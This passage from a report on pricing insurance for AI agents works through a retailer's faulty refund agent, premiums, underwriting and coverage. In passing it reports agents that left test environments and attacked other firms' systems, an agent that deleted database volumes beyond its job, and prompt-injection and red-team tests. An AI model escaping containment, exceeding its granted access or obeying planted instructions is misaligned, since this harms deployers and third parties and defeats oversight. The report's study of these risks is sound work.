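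The database's growth is a poor guide to how often AI fails. The database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July, an increase of 36%. But an incident may enter the database long after it happened. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes searching news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. In the next roundup, Atherton (2026) mentions a cluster of reports from Kosovo and warns that editorial work can produce such clusters. If an actuary fitted a trend to these counts, the trend would partly reflect which news the editors had searched.

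Many incidents never reach a public collection. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) searched financial regulators' websites and found 20 trading errors attributed to AI-driven systems since 2010, none of which appeared in any of four well-known incident databases. The researchers then used the 20 cases to generate 2,999 artificial ones. Artificial records are useful for testing a database's design, but an actuary can't use them to learn about kinds of loss that are missing from the original 20.

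Trout and colleagues say that public incident databases rarely, if ever, give exact costs. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains how language models classify entries in the AI Incident Database, including by severity of harm, but the severity grades aren't dollar amounts. For now, such databases are most useful as a source of scenarios. The retailer can search them for failures it hadn't considered, then estimate what each would cost in its own business.

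### Are failures becoming rarer?

Trout and colleagues tried to measure AI incidents relative to usage, much as road deaths are measured per mile driven. Their incident index for 2023 to 2025 averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and safety disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of accounts Anthropic banned. Their usage index combines users of Gemini and ChatGPT, messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and businesses' spending on access to models, which gets double weight. Both indices start at 1 in 2023.

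By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio between them was about 0.20, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by roughly 80%. To test the result, the researchers removed one or two of the series in every possible combination, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions.

The trend is encouraging, but it is weak evidence, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge at length. It rests on three annual figures, and some series have no data for 2023. The companies' disclosures include harm they prevented, and the numbers rise when a company looks harder for misuse. Most of the usage figures cover consumers, not businesses that use agents. Journalists may also report fewer failures as AI becomes routine, which would lower the ratio even if agents were no more reliable. Removing one series at a time does not protect against a gap that most of them share, such as failures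 that companies don't disclose.

Even if the ratio is right, the number of incidents nearly quadrupled, because use grew faster than the failure rate fell. A retailer that gives a more reliable agent many more cases could still lose more money. The index also doesn't measure the size of losses, and Trout and colleagues think the largest are growing. They contrast the Air Canada case, which was over a few hundred dollars, with a lawsuit over false claims in Google's AI search results that allegedly cost the solar company Wolf River Electric tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

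### Tests in place of history

A deployer with little history can produce some evidence by testing the agent. Trout and colleagues propose two kinds of test. A *performance evaluation* gives the agent realistic tasks and counts how often it fails, which helps estimate how often losses will occur. In *red teaming*, testers try to make the agent do as much damage as possible, which helps estimate how severe the worst losses could be.

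Unlike industry loss data, these tests measure the current version of this particular agent, with its own instructions, tools and safeguards. An average over many firms would hide the differences between two agents that run on the same model.

A performance evaluation would probably have caught the faulty update. The updated agent made 525 wrong refunds in the bad week. An ordinary week has a fifth as many late parcels, so the agent would make about 105 wrong refunds, or 2.7% of the roughly 3,850 cases the retailer handles each week. A test on 3,000 typical cases would have produced about 80. Someone would still have had to recognise them as wrong, which is difficult when the instructions don't mention late delivery.

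A red team at the retailer might try to persuade the agent to pay its $500 maximum on every case. If it succeeded, the retailer would know that the agent could lose $2 million in 4,000 cases, or about a week's work. The retailer would learn less from a failed attack, because a cleverer attacker might still succeed. Trout and colleagues therefore overstate what a failed attack can prove when they say that red teaming "bounds the upper end" of severity. A weekly spending limit in the payment system is a firmer bound, because it holds whatever the agent decides.

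Simulated attacks also test only part of the risk. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker's instruction. Their registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, and the refund week would have been another. Testers can look for such failures by giving the agent ordinary work under bad conditions. For complex systems, Trout and colleagues recommend *chaos testing*, in which testers introduce faults on purpose. The retailer could give the agent wrong delivery dates, or simulate a storm that delays half the week's parcels.

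For losses below the maximum, Trout and colleagues suggest estimating costs from similar incidents that didn't involve AI. A leak of customer records probably costs about the same whether an agent or an employee caused it. The method works less well for refunds. A clerk's mistaken refund also costs $80, but a clerk is unlikely to repeat it hundreds of times before anyone notices.

### What a clean test leaves open

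Suppose the agent completes 3,000 tests without a severe error, such as paying a customer who never placed an order. Its true rate of severe errors could still be above zero. If the agent makes a severe error in a share *p* of cases, the chance that 3,000 independent tests all come out clean is

(1 − *p*)^3000

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the tests rule out only rates above about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives approximately the same limit. In 200,000 cases a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean 200 severe errors. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one severe error a year, the retailer would need 600,000 clean tests, or three years' worth of cases.

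The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real work. If the retailer had written 100 test cases and run each one 30 times, it would have 3,000 results but only 100 situations. For an error that depends entirely on the situation, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3%, or 6,000 cases a year.

Simulated customers may also be more orderly than real ones. Trout and colleagues warn that an agent may refuse an improper request at first but grant it by the tenth message, so short test conversations could miss the problem. Faulty answer keys, like those in the airline benchmark, can distort the results in either direction.

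The retailer also can't use a test's error rate directly in the loss model, because the test measures errors per case and the model uses loss events per year. Errors that share a cause count as one event, so 200 severe errors could be anything from one event to 200. To convert the error rate into a yearly number of events, the retailer has to know why the errors happen and how quickly it would notice them.

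Test results and loss records both go out of date. Trout and colleagues mention standards that require technical tests every quarter, but a provider could release an update the day after a test. The retailer should therefore retest after every change to the model, the instructions or the tools. Loss records go out of date partly because firms learn from their losses. *Functional Correlation Approach to Operational Risk in Banking Organizations* observes that a bank usually changes a process that has failed, so its past losses can be a misleading guide to future ones.

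An agent's past runs are more useful for estimating losses when its job is narrow. Xu and colleagues argue that past runs are comparable only if the agent has a defined role, with a fixed type of task and limited permissions. They prove, for a simplified model, that the number of past runs an insurer needs grows with the number of features needed to describe each run. By that standard, losses from the refund agent should be much easier to estimate than losses from an office assistant with a wide range of tasks and permissions.

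### The retailer's estimate

The retailer has one event, some test results and the opinions of its staff. A *Bayesian* estimate combines them by starting with a belief about the rate of loss events, called a *prior*, and updating it as evidence arrives. The *gamma distribution* is a convenient prior for the rate of a Poisson process, with two parameters, shape and rate. The shape acts like the number of events already seen, and the rate parameter acts like the number of years spent watching for them.

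The retailer chooses a shape of 1 and a rate of 2, as if it had already watched the agent for two years and seen one event. This represents a belief in half an event a year. It then adds its real experience of one event in one year:

updated frequency = (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1) = 2/3 of an event a year

The estimate is very uncertain. Under the updated distribution, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is between about 0.08 and 1.9 events a year, or between one every twelve years and nearly two a year. The retailer also has to count all the time the agent has been running, because counting only from the week of the refunds would greatly overstate the rate.

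No public collection could have supplied the prior, so the retailer should show how much the updated rate depends on it. A prior of one event in one year would have given an updated rate of 1 event a year, and a prior of one event in four years would have given 0.4. The retailer can also give old evidence less weight. If it thinks its first year is half as relevant now that it has rewritten the instructions, it can count that year as half an event in half a year. Adding this to the prior of one event in two years gives 1.5 events in 2.5 years, or 0.6 a year.

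For severity, the retailer settles on three possible sizes of loss.

| Cost of an event | Probability | What might happen | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 80% | Another week like the last one | $32,000 |
| $100,000 | 18% | A similar fault that takes longer to notice | $18,000 |
| $2,000,000 | 2% | The agent pays $500 in each of 4,000 cases | $40,000 |
| **Average** | | | **$90,000** |

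The expected annual loss is 2/3 × $90,000, or $60,000.

This figure is an average over many possible years, not a prediction for next year. At a rate of two-thirds of a loss event per year, about half of all years would have no loss event, and most of the others would bring losses of between $40,000 and $200,000. An insurer would charge more than $60,000 to cover the risk, partly because of its expenses and partly because the same fault could affect many of its customers at once.

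### When one rare loss dominates the average

The largest loss accounts for 2% of events but 44% of their average cost. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when very large losses are rare but a few of them can make up much of the total.

The trouble is that the retailer has almost no evidence for the 2%. Suppose the true figure is 4%, and the probability of the smallest loss is 78% instead of 80%. The average cost of an event becomes

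(0.78 × $40,000) + (0.18 × $100,000) + (0.04 × $2,000,000) = $129,200

The expected annual loss rises from $60,000 to about $86,000, an increase of 44%.

Years of records would hardly help the retailer choose between the two figures. At two-thirds of an event a year, it would see about seven events in a decade. Probably none of them would cost $2 million, since the chance of seeing no such loss is 87% if the true probability is 2% per event and 75% if it is 4%. If the retailer then averaged only the losses it had seen, it would typically get about $51,000 an event, or $34,000 a year, and would badly underestimate the risk.

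The effect on a bad year is far greater. Suppose losses occur at a rate of exactly two-thirds per year. If each loss has a 2% chance of being the largest size, the worst 2% of years start at about $200,000 in losses. If that chance is 4%, they start at $2 million. Nobody could detect this change in ten years of data, yet it multiplies the threshold by ten. Banks were trying to estimate losses in a year far rarer than one in 50.

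The size of the largest loss matters as much as its probability. If the largest loss were $4 million and its probability stayed at 2%, the average cost would be $130,000, almost the same as in the 4% case. The retailer can do little to measure the probability, but it can control the size by limiting how much the agent may pay out in a week.

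## Setting the price of cover

Even with limits on what the agent can pay out, its errors might cost the retailer more than the retailer can afford. An insurer will take on part of that risk for a premium. The premium will differ from the retailer's expected loss of $60,000 a year, because the insurer pays only part of each loss and has costs of its own.

### From expected loss to premium

Suppose the policy has a deductible of $25,000 and a limit of $1,000,000. For each event, the insurer pays the part of the loss above $25,000, up to $1,000,000.

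| Cost of an event | Insurer pays | Retailer bears | Probability | Contribution to the average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 | 80% | $12,000 |
| $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 | 18% | $13,500 |
| $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 2% | $20,000 |
| **Average** | | | | **$45,500** |

With an average of two-thirds of an event a year, the insurer expects to pay $30,333 annually. The retailer bears the other $29,667 of its expected loss, including about $16,667 in deductibles and $13,000 for the part of a $2 million loss that exceeds the limit.

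The insurer also has to pay staff, brokers and claims investigators, and it wants a profit. If these take 35% of the premium, 65% is left for claims:

$30,333 ÷ 0.65 = $46,667

Simply adding 35% to $30,333 would give $40,950, and 65% of that wouldn't cover the expected claims.

A premium of $46,667 would be enough if every year were average. But the insurer might have to pay $1,000,000 in a single year, so it needs capital behind the policy, and the investors who supply that capital expect a return. Suppose the insurer holds $100,000 for this policy and its investors require 10% a year. The capital charge is then $10,000:

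($30,333 + $10,000) ÷ 0.65 = $62,051

With the policy, the retailer's expected cost, including the premium and the losses it keeps, is $91,718 a year, which is $31,718 more than its expected losses without insurance. The policy is worth buying if the retailer could survive a loss of $1 million but not one of $2 million. A much larger retailer would probably do better to bear the risk itself.

Small losses are expensive to insure because the insurer keeps 35% of the premium charged to cover them. If the retailer raised its deductible to $50,000, it would expect to bear $11,000 more in losses each year, but its annual premium would fall by about $16,900.

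The premium also depends on the insurer's guess about the rarest loss. If the insurer thought the chance of a $2 million event was 4% instead of 2%, it would charge about $82,300, even with the same capital charge. If it thought the largest event would cost $4 million, the premium wouldn't change, because the limit caps the insurer's payment and the retailer would bear all of the extra loss.

### What the insurer measures

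To quote for other customers, the insurer needs a measure of *exposure*, the amount of risky activity it covers. The retailer's premium is about 31 cents for each of its 200,000 cases, but insurers don't usually measure exposure in cases.

| Measure of exposure | What the insurer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue or headcount | The firm's accounts | Doesn't change when an agent gets more work |
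| Usage, such as the volume of text processed | Data from the deployer or model provider | Treats a summary and a payment alike |
| Individual actions | A check before each action | Someone has to price every action in advance |
| Whole tasks | Traces, and the value of what the agent could damage | Needs access to traces and comparable past tasks |

Trout and colleagues consider company size a crude measure, because a firm that occasionally uses AI to summarise documents may have the same revenue as one that runs many AI customer-service agents. They would prefer usage data, which model providers could supply automatically, much as some car insurers collect driving data. They also cite anecdotal evidence that usage changes sharply when a firm moves from a pilot to full production. A premium based on last year's revenue would not reflect that change.

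Losses don't necessarily rise in proportion to usage, though. If the retailer's cases doubled, a faulty update would still be one event, but it would cost about twice as much by the time somebody noticed. If every loss in the table doubled while the deductible and limit stayed the same, the average payment would rise from $45,500 to $95,500, slightly more than double. Without the limit, the increase would be much larger.

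*Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a much finer measure, in which software would price each consequential action before the agent takes it by comparing it with a safe default, such as passing the case to a person. Each price would be deducted from a fixed reserve, and an action that the remaining reserve couldn't cover would be downgraded or sent to someone for a decision. A shared reserve would shrink with each of the retailer's 1,000 payments of $80, all of which a ceiling on individual refunds missed. The scheme still depends on somebody setting sensible prices, and the paper presents it as a framework for testing rather than an established method.

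### Trout and colleagues' formula

Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula for pricing an agent:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss, where probability is the chance of an event per unit of exposure. The system factor raises or lowers the price according to the agent's design and safeguards. The sector factor reflects the sector the agent works in, since an error in financial services can bring regulatory action that an error in stock control would not. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for losses that could affect many customers at once.

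For the retailer, severity could be the $45,500 average payment, exposure 200,000 cases and probability one event per 300,000 cases. Multiplying them gives the familiar $30,333. Suppose the insurer takes off 10% for good safeguards, makes no adjustment for the sector and adds 20% for accumulation. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so the 35% has to go in as part of the profit margin:

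($30,333 × 0.9 × 1 × 1.2) ÷ 0.65 = $50,400

The discount for safeguards could be much larger than 10%. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers' prices have varied by up to about 40% depending on the findings of engineering reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. If the retailer's payment system stopped the agent before any event could cost more than $500,000, the average payment would fall to $35,000, and the premium before the capital charge would fall by 23%, from $46,667 to about $35,900.

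The formula makes it easy to count a safeguard twice. If testers measured the agent's error rate with its safeguards on, the probability already reflects them, and a further discount would make the premium too low. Multiplying by an accumulation loading is also accurate only if a firm's share of a common disaster is proportional to its everyday losses. But a careful firm with few errors of its own could depend on a faulty model just as heavily as a careless firm.

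Trout and colleagues give no values for the factors, so the formula is more a list of what an insurer should consider than a way to calculate a price. The formula also relies heavily on technical tests, which the lead author's employer sells together with insurance.

### Pricing a task from its trace

Underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk, and on what terms. In *trace-economic underwriting*, Xu and colleagues price an *episode*, which combines one customer, one task and the trace the agent leaves, because the same model can be harmless in a test system and catastrophic in a financial one. The record of an episode also includes the value of the task, the value of the assets at risk, the cost of checking the agent's work before it acts, and the expected loss the customer could claim.

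The method starts by scoring each action in the trace. For coding tasks, the score is

action score = irreversibility × (0.35 × reach + 0.25 × uncertainty + 0.15 × timing + 0.25 × attribution)

Reach is how much the action could affect, converted to a number between 0 and 1. Attribution is how clearly the records would show that the agent caused a loss. Everything else is multiplied by irreversibility, so an action that only reads data scores zero no matter how uncertain the agent was. By default, a completed financial transaction has an irreversibility of 0.90 and a permanent deletion has 1.00.

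The score for the whole trace is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the worst fifth of actions, which stops a long run of harmless steps from hiding a dangerous one. A standard S-shaped curve then turns the trace score, *R*, into a probability of loss:

probability of loss = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6*R*))

The expected claim is

expected claim = probability of loss × attribution × (1 − customer's share) × average insured loss

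The customer's share, or *coinsurance*, is the percentage of each covered loss that the customer agrees to bear. The average insured loss is the average amount left after the deductible and limit are applied, which is $45,500 for the retailer. If the attribution were 0.9 and the retailer bore 20% of each covered loss, that $45,500 would fall to $32,760.

Finally, the premium adds a charge for bad outcomes:

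premium = 1.05 × expected claim + λ × CVaR + $50

Here CVaR is the average claim in the worst 5% of cases, λ (lambda) sets how much the insurer charges for it, and the $50 covers administration.

#### A worked premium

In the paper's worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then changes a live database without a dry run. Of the ten actions in the trace, the database change scores 0.621, an edit to the program scores 0.081, and the other eight, which only read or test, score zero. These scores give a trace score of 0.290 and a 22.1% probability of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and with λ at 0.3 the premium is $12,324.

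That is 42% of the amount at stake, for a single task. Few customers would pay it when an engineer could review the work for $80, according to the paper's default figures.

The example also departs from the stated rule. The worst fifth of ten actions is two actions, which average 0.351, but the calculation uses only the worst one, 0.621. Following the rule would lower the probability of loss to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. The discrepancy matters mainly because it shows how much a small choice in the scoring can change the price.

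If an insurer raised the premium after seeing the agent do something dangerous during the insured task, the customer would be paying for the risk it wanted to insure. Xu and colleagues' main method therefore sets prices from completed past traces and uses the current trace only to trigger checks agreed in advance. But their appendix describes a premium index that rises and falls during a task, which would bring the problem back if the insurer charged by it.

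#### The test on simulated customers

Xu and colleagues had no settled claims for agent errors to use, so they built an artificial portfolio of 25,000 episodes. It had four kinds of customer, whose average assets at risk ranged from $2,000 for those whose agents mostly read data to $250,000 for those running financial operations. The simulation gave each episode a hidden probability of failure and generated a trace from it. The researchers then compared different prices with each episode's true expected loss.

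A flat price for everyone who used the same product was wrong by $17,700 on average. Basing the price on the customer, task and trace reduced the average error to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial customers received a subsidy of up to $55,000.

The result clearly shows why a flat price is unfair when customers have very different amounts at risk. It is much weaker evidence that traces predict losses. The simulation gave runs with a high probability of failure risky-looking traces, so a method based on the traces was bound to recover much of that built-in link. On real coding runs, as noted earlier, the same kind of score identified the more dangerous of two runs only about 64% of the time.

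The researchers also priced 1,000 real coding traces, each time leaving out one kind of customer when setting the prices and then testing the prices on that kind. For financial customers, the average error fell from $6,080 to $1,890, though there were only 41 of them. But the "true" losses in this test came from the researchers' rules too, and the prices shared many inputs with the losses they were checked against, including the trace score and the value of the customer's assets.

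The method's main weakness is that its loss figures come from rules Xu and colleagues wrote, not from claims that insurers paid. The expert audit described earlier accepted nearly all of the labels, but it doesn't replace claims data. The reviewing expert started from suggested labels, which makes agreement more likely. The expert also found the reason given for the loss fully convincing in only 53.7% of cases and at least partly convincing in the rest. Xu and colleagues say their results should be used to compare pricing methods, not to set final rates.

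#### Whether the premiums would cover the claims

Accurate prices didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent. The researchers counted it as solvent if one period's premiums covered that period's claims and administrative costs, without drawing on capital or *reinsurance*, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves.

| Charge for bad outcomes (λ) | Solvent with the trace-based premium | Solvent with a rival formula that undercharges for bad outcomes |
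|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23.8% | 1.7% |
| 1.0 | 79.8% | 4.5% |

At the level used in the worked example, premiums failed to cover losses in about three simulations out of four. A real insurer would have capital, so the test is harsher than reality, but it shows that knowing each customer's average loss is not enough. A higher charge helps the insurer but drives away customers. In the artificial portfolio, with no checks on the agent, the share of episodes for which cover was worth its price fell from 78.7% to 51.5% as λ rose from 0.3 to 1.0.

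### Adverse selection

Customers usually know more about their own agents than the insurer does. *Adverse selection* occurs when those who expect large losses buy insurance and those who expect small ones don't.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 retailers and can't tell them apart. Half have tested their agents carefully and will each claim $10,000 a year on average, and the other half will each claim $50,000. To cover the claims alone, the insurer charges everyone $30,000. The careful retailers find this too expensive and leave. The remaining 50 claim $50,000 each, so the insurer must raise its price to $50,000, and careful retailers can no longer find cover at a sensible price. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, low-risk customers left in the same way, and the flat premium rose towards the cost of insuring financial firms.

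The insurer can avoid this by finding out who is careful, but a questionnaire may not be enough. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the insurance adviser Joerg Proeve recalls that cyber insurers used to ask whether applicants required a second proof of identity at login. Many said yes but hadn't set it up properly. Proeve adds that customers hesitate to share internal data because an insurer might use it against them in a dispute. Insurers also have a reason not to look, because one that finds a weakness and does nothing about it could face a claim itself.

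### Moral hazard

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the consequences. In the refund week, clear instructions would have cost the retailer $1,000 to write and reduced the wrong refunds from $42,000 to $4,000. If a policy covered every dollar, clear instructions would save the retailer nothing on refunds, though a claim might raise its next premium. With a $25,000 deductible, the retailer would bear $25,000 of the loss under the vague instructions and $4,000 under the clear ones, so the clear ones would save it $21,000 on refunds.

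Once a loss has passed the $25,000 deductible, a retailer that notices the problem has little financial reason to fix it quickly, because the insurer pays for the next million dollars of wrong refunds. Coinsurance strengthens that incentive. If the retailer bore 20% of everything above the deductible, another $100,000 of errors would cost it $20,000.

Xu and colleagues identify two further forms of the problem. A model provider or agent vendor with full cover has less reason to invest in safety, and an insured customer may give its agent riskier work. An insurer can respond by requiring customers to disclose what their agents do and to accept a new price when that changes.

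How much insurers reduce losses probably depends on the market as well as the contract. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies four influences on their efforts: the type of policyholder, risk and insurer, and the structure of the market.

Cyber insurance offers some evidence that active insurers do better. Trout and colleagues report that the best-performing quarter of large US cyber insurers paid out about 29% of their premiums in claims and related costs on average, more than 20 percentage points below the market's ratio. They credit careful selection of customers, required security measures and advice on preventing losses. But they defined that quarter by its results, so it would have looked better than average even if luck were the only difference. The gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened during the ransomware attacks of 2020 and 2021, which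 fits their explanation better, though attackers may have happened to target some insurers' customers more than others'.

### Why a shared shock doesn't average out

An insurer can normally make its results more predictable by insuring more customers. One retailer's yearly claims under this policy would have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of about $119,000. If retailers' losses were unrelated, the standard deviation of average yearly claims per retailer would be about $11,900 across 100 such retailers and about $1,190 across 10,000.

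A faulty model update breaks this pattern because it affects many retailers in the same year. Xu and colleagues divide years into two kinds. With probability *q*, a year has a shock that all customers share, and otherwise it is ordinary. As the number of customers grows,

variance of the average claim → *q* × (1 − *q*) × (average claim in a shock year − average claim in an ordinary year)²

The proof splits the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, into two parts. The first is the variation between customers within the same kind of year, which shrinks towards zero as customers are added. The second is the difference between the two kinds of year, which doesn't shrink because it doesn't depend on the number of customers.

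Suppose the chance of a shock is 2% a year. The average claim is $25,333 in an ordinary year and $275,333 in a shock year, so the long-run average is still $30,333. The variance approaches

0.02 × 0.98 × ($250,000)²

and its square root is $35,000. However many retailers the insurer covers, the standard deviation of the average claim can't fall below $35,000, which is more than the average itself.

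Adding customers makes the possible shortfall larger. From each $62,051 premium, the insurer has $40,333 left after expenses and profit. In a shock year it would be short by $235,000 per retailer, or $235 million for 1,000 retailers and $2.35 billion for 10,000. The paper also proves that if an insurer's assets per customer stay below the average claim in a shock year, its chance of ruin with a very large portfolio is at least *q*, here 2% a year. The $100,000 of capital behind the retailer's policy wouldn't be enough to raise the insurer's assets to that level.

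The formula doesn't give *q*, and there is little history from which to estimate it. Trout and colleagues describe a possible warning in 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable and reversed the change a week later because users found it sycophantic. Cloud companies, popular agent tools and court rulings could also affect many insured firms at once. But many developers keep a second provider's model as a backup, and a provider's different models may not fail in the same way. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is currently low or manageable but expect it to grow quickly.

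Buying AI services from several vendors may not spread the risk. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026), which is about insurers' own use of AI, notes that two vendors' services share a source of error if both run on the same underlying model. Insurers could therefore all misprice the same risk, and they could also be insuring customers who all depend on that model.

An insurer needs to cap the total it could owe because of any one model. Armilla, which sells AI liability cover through the Lloyd's insurance market in London, advertises limits of up to $25 million for each insured firm and up to $5 million for each model. If the second limit applies separately to each firm, 100 firms with the same faulty model could claim $500 million in total. An insurer can also buy reinsurance or exclude failures of the underlying model, although that exclusion might remove the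 cover the retailer most wants. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the US think tank CSIS, proposes government support, modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents, for catastrophic losses that hit many firms at once.

### What insurers charged for in 2026

Insurers have said more about the factors behind their prices than about the prices themselves. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, technology firms can buy ordinary professional liability cover with an AI clause added, at a price based on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. The seller doesn't assess how the AI behaves. Vouch, which sells such cover, also lists a firm's rate of spending, its move into regulated industries and its contractual obligations as pricing factors. None of these factors would distinguish an agent that can pay $500 on its own from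 one that can only draft a reply.

Specialists look more closely at the system. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs thousands of simulated attacks, and Testudo relies on data from lawsuits. The cyber insurer Cowbell added AI factors to its ratings in July. Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial", so there is hardly a market price to compare with the retailer's $62,051. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that transactions by autonomous agents could lead insurers to change how they assess and price risks.

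Published models don't show whether the retailer's $62,051 premium is cheap. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates firms adopting AI, uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95 to cover expected losses, extreme losses, expenses and capital, while the retailer's premium is about 2.05 times its expected claims. But the 2.95 is an assumption of the simulation, and the paper also tests values from 2.65 to 3.25.

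### Can anyone price an agent yet?

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued in June 2026 that insurers lack the evidence to price AI properly. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) summarises its complaint that current tests were not designed for insurance and focus on measured performance instead of behaviour in real conditions. Gallagher Re was particularly concerned about powerful models that only selected partners can use. Its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, said that a model outsiders can't evaluate "cannot be meaningfully priced" (*Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, Insurance Business). Insurers would charge more to cover such a model because they are uncertain about its risk.

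AIUC plans to have auditors try to make agents fail, leak data or act dangerously, and to set prices according to the results (Fortune, 2025). Its co-founder Rune Kvist compared this to cheaper car insurance for vehicles with airbags and anti-lock brakes. Trout and colleagues similarly argue that tests can substitute for missing claims data if insurers repeat them often and monitor agents between tests.

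The comparison with airbags assumes that test scores predict an agent's losses. Car insurers can check whether cars with a safety feature produce fewer or smaller claims, but Proeve knows of no public demonstration that a test score predicts how often an agent causes losses, how large they are and how they add up across many customers. Proeve also objects that a company can't provide independent evidence about an agent it wants to insure. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems, which would address the lack of independence but wouldn't show that test scores predict losses.

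An insurer can still quote a price even if it can't predict losses accurately. The retailer's agent has one job, the policy caps each payment at $1,000,000, and tests can show how often the agent makes mistakes in ordinary cases. But an insurer unsure whether the chance of the largest loss is 2% or 4% might charge $82,300 instead of $62,051, so better evidence could be worth up to about $20,000 a year to the retailer.

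When losses arise separately at each firm, an insurer that sets its premium too low can see its claims rise and correct the price the next year. For a shock that hits every customer at once, years without claims are only weak evidence that the premium is adequate. If the chance of such a shock is 2% a year, an insurer has about an 82% chance of seeing none in ten years, and an inadequate premium would look profitable throughout that time.

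## What insurance covers and how a claim is tested

The retailer's insurance might not cover a week like the one in March. An insurer owes money only for the kinds of events its policy describes. Most business policies describe events that involve a hacker, a thief, an injured person or a dissatisfied client, and the refund week involved none of them.

### Policies a firm may already have

One AI incident can fall under several insurance policies. In a guide for risk managers, the insurer Chubb lists six kinds of policy, including cover for directors accused of poor oversight. Four of the six matter most for AI agents.

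| Policy | What usually triggers payment | Agent losses that fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A security event, such as a break-in or a theft of data | Wrong payments by an agent that used its normal access |
| Professional liability | A client's claim that the firm did its work carelessly | The firm's own losses |
| General liability | Injury, damage to physical property, or harms such as defamation | Lost money and, in the US, lost data |
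| Crime | Theft or fraud by an employee or an outsider | Honest mistakes |

Cyber insurance seems the natural type of insurance for losses from agent errors, and some cyber policies also cover accidental outages. PocketOS might have had a claim under such a policy for the time it spent without its database. The refund agent caused no outage. The retailer's systems worked throughout, and the money went out through the normal payment process.

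Professional liability insurance could help PocketOS if the car rental firms sued it, but not the retailer, because nobody has made a claim against it. These policies also commonly exclude liability for promises that go beyond what the law requires. Armilla suggests that buyers ask their brokers whether this exclusion leaves guarantees to their own customers uninsured.

The standard US general liability form covers damage to tangible property and states that "electronic data is not tangible property", so deleting a database doesn't count as property damage. Crime insurance might pay if a fraudster manipulated the AI agent. But US courts have disagreed about whether a loss results directly from fraud when the fraudster tricks an employee into making the payment. The same question arises when an agent obeys instructions planted on a web page.

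A firm with all four policies may face a dispute with each insurer. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a report in which AIUC expects disputes over which policy covers a loss. For example, the firm may blame the agent's developer, while the developer says the firm configured the agent badly.

### Valid access and the "security event"

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had left controlled test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) says the incidents caused no reported damage but raised the question of whether an AI system can be a "cyber attacker" under policies that insurers wrote with people in mind.

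A company attacked by such an agent is probably covered, because something entered its systems without permission. There would be much doubt only if the policy defined an attacker as a person. Coverage is less clear for the developer, because it deliberately gave the agent its access and nobody broke into the developer's own systems. The developer might need liability cover for the victims' claims, and the insurer could question whether a security failure had occurred.

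Ordinary deployers can face the same problem. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. If the agent instead exploits a flaw and exposes sensitive data, the company has a loss but no conventional hacker, and the agent's initial access may have been authorised.

A dispute would probably depend on whether "unauthorised" refers to the login or to the action. The PocketOS agent had a valid token, but deleting volumes wasn't its job. PocketOS has a good argument if the policy covers any use of credentials for a purpose the firm didn't approve, but a weak one if it covers only intruders. Neither reading helps the retailer, because the refund agent used its own access to do its own job.

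Insurers are mostly clarifying their cyber policies instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal. QBE, for instance, still pays when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. That helps with a data leak but not with a bad decision. If an agent working as designed makes a costly decision, some insurers may classify it as a non-cyber event. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla, which sells cover for such losses, says the hard cases have "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use".

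### Exclusions for AI

Other insurers are excluding AI losses. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that many US insurers use. In January 2026, it introduced generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance, according to the law firm Fenwick. Each insurer chooses whether to add them to its policies.

| Form | Harm it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
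|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and damage under separate cover for a firm's products and completed work |

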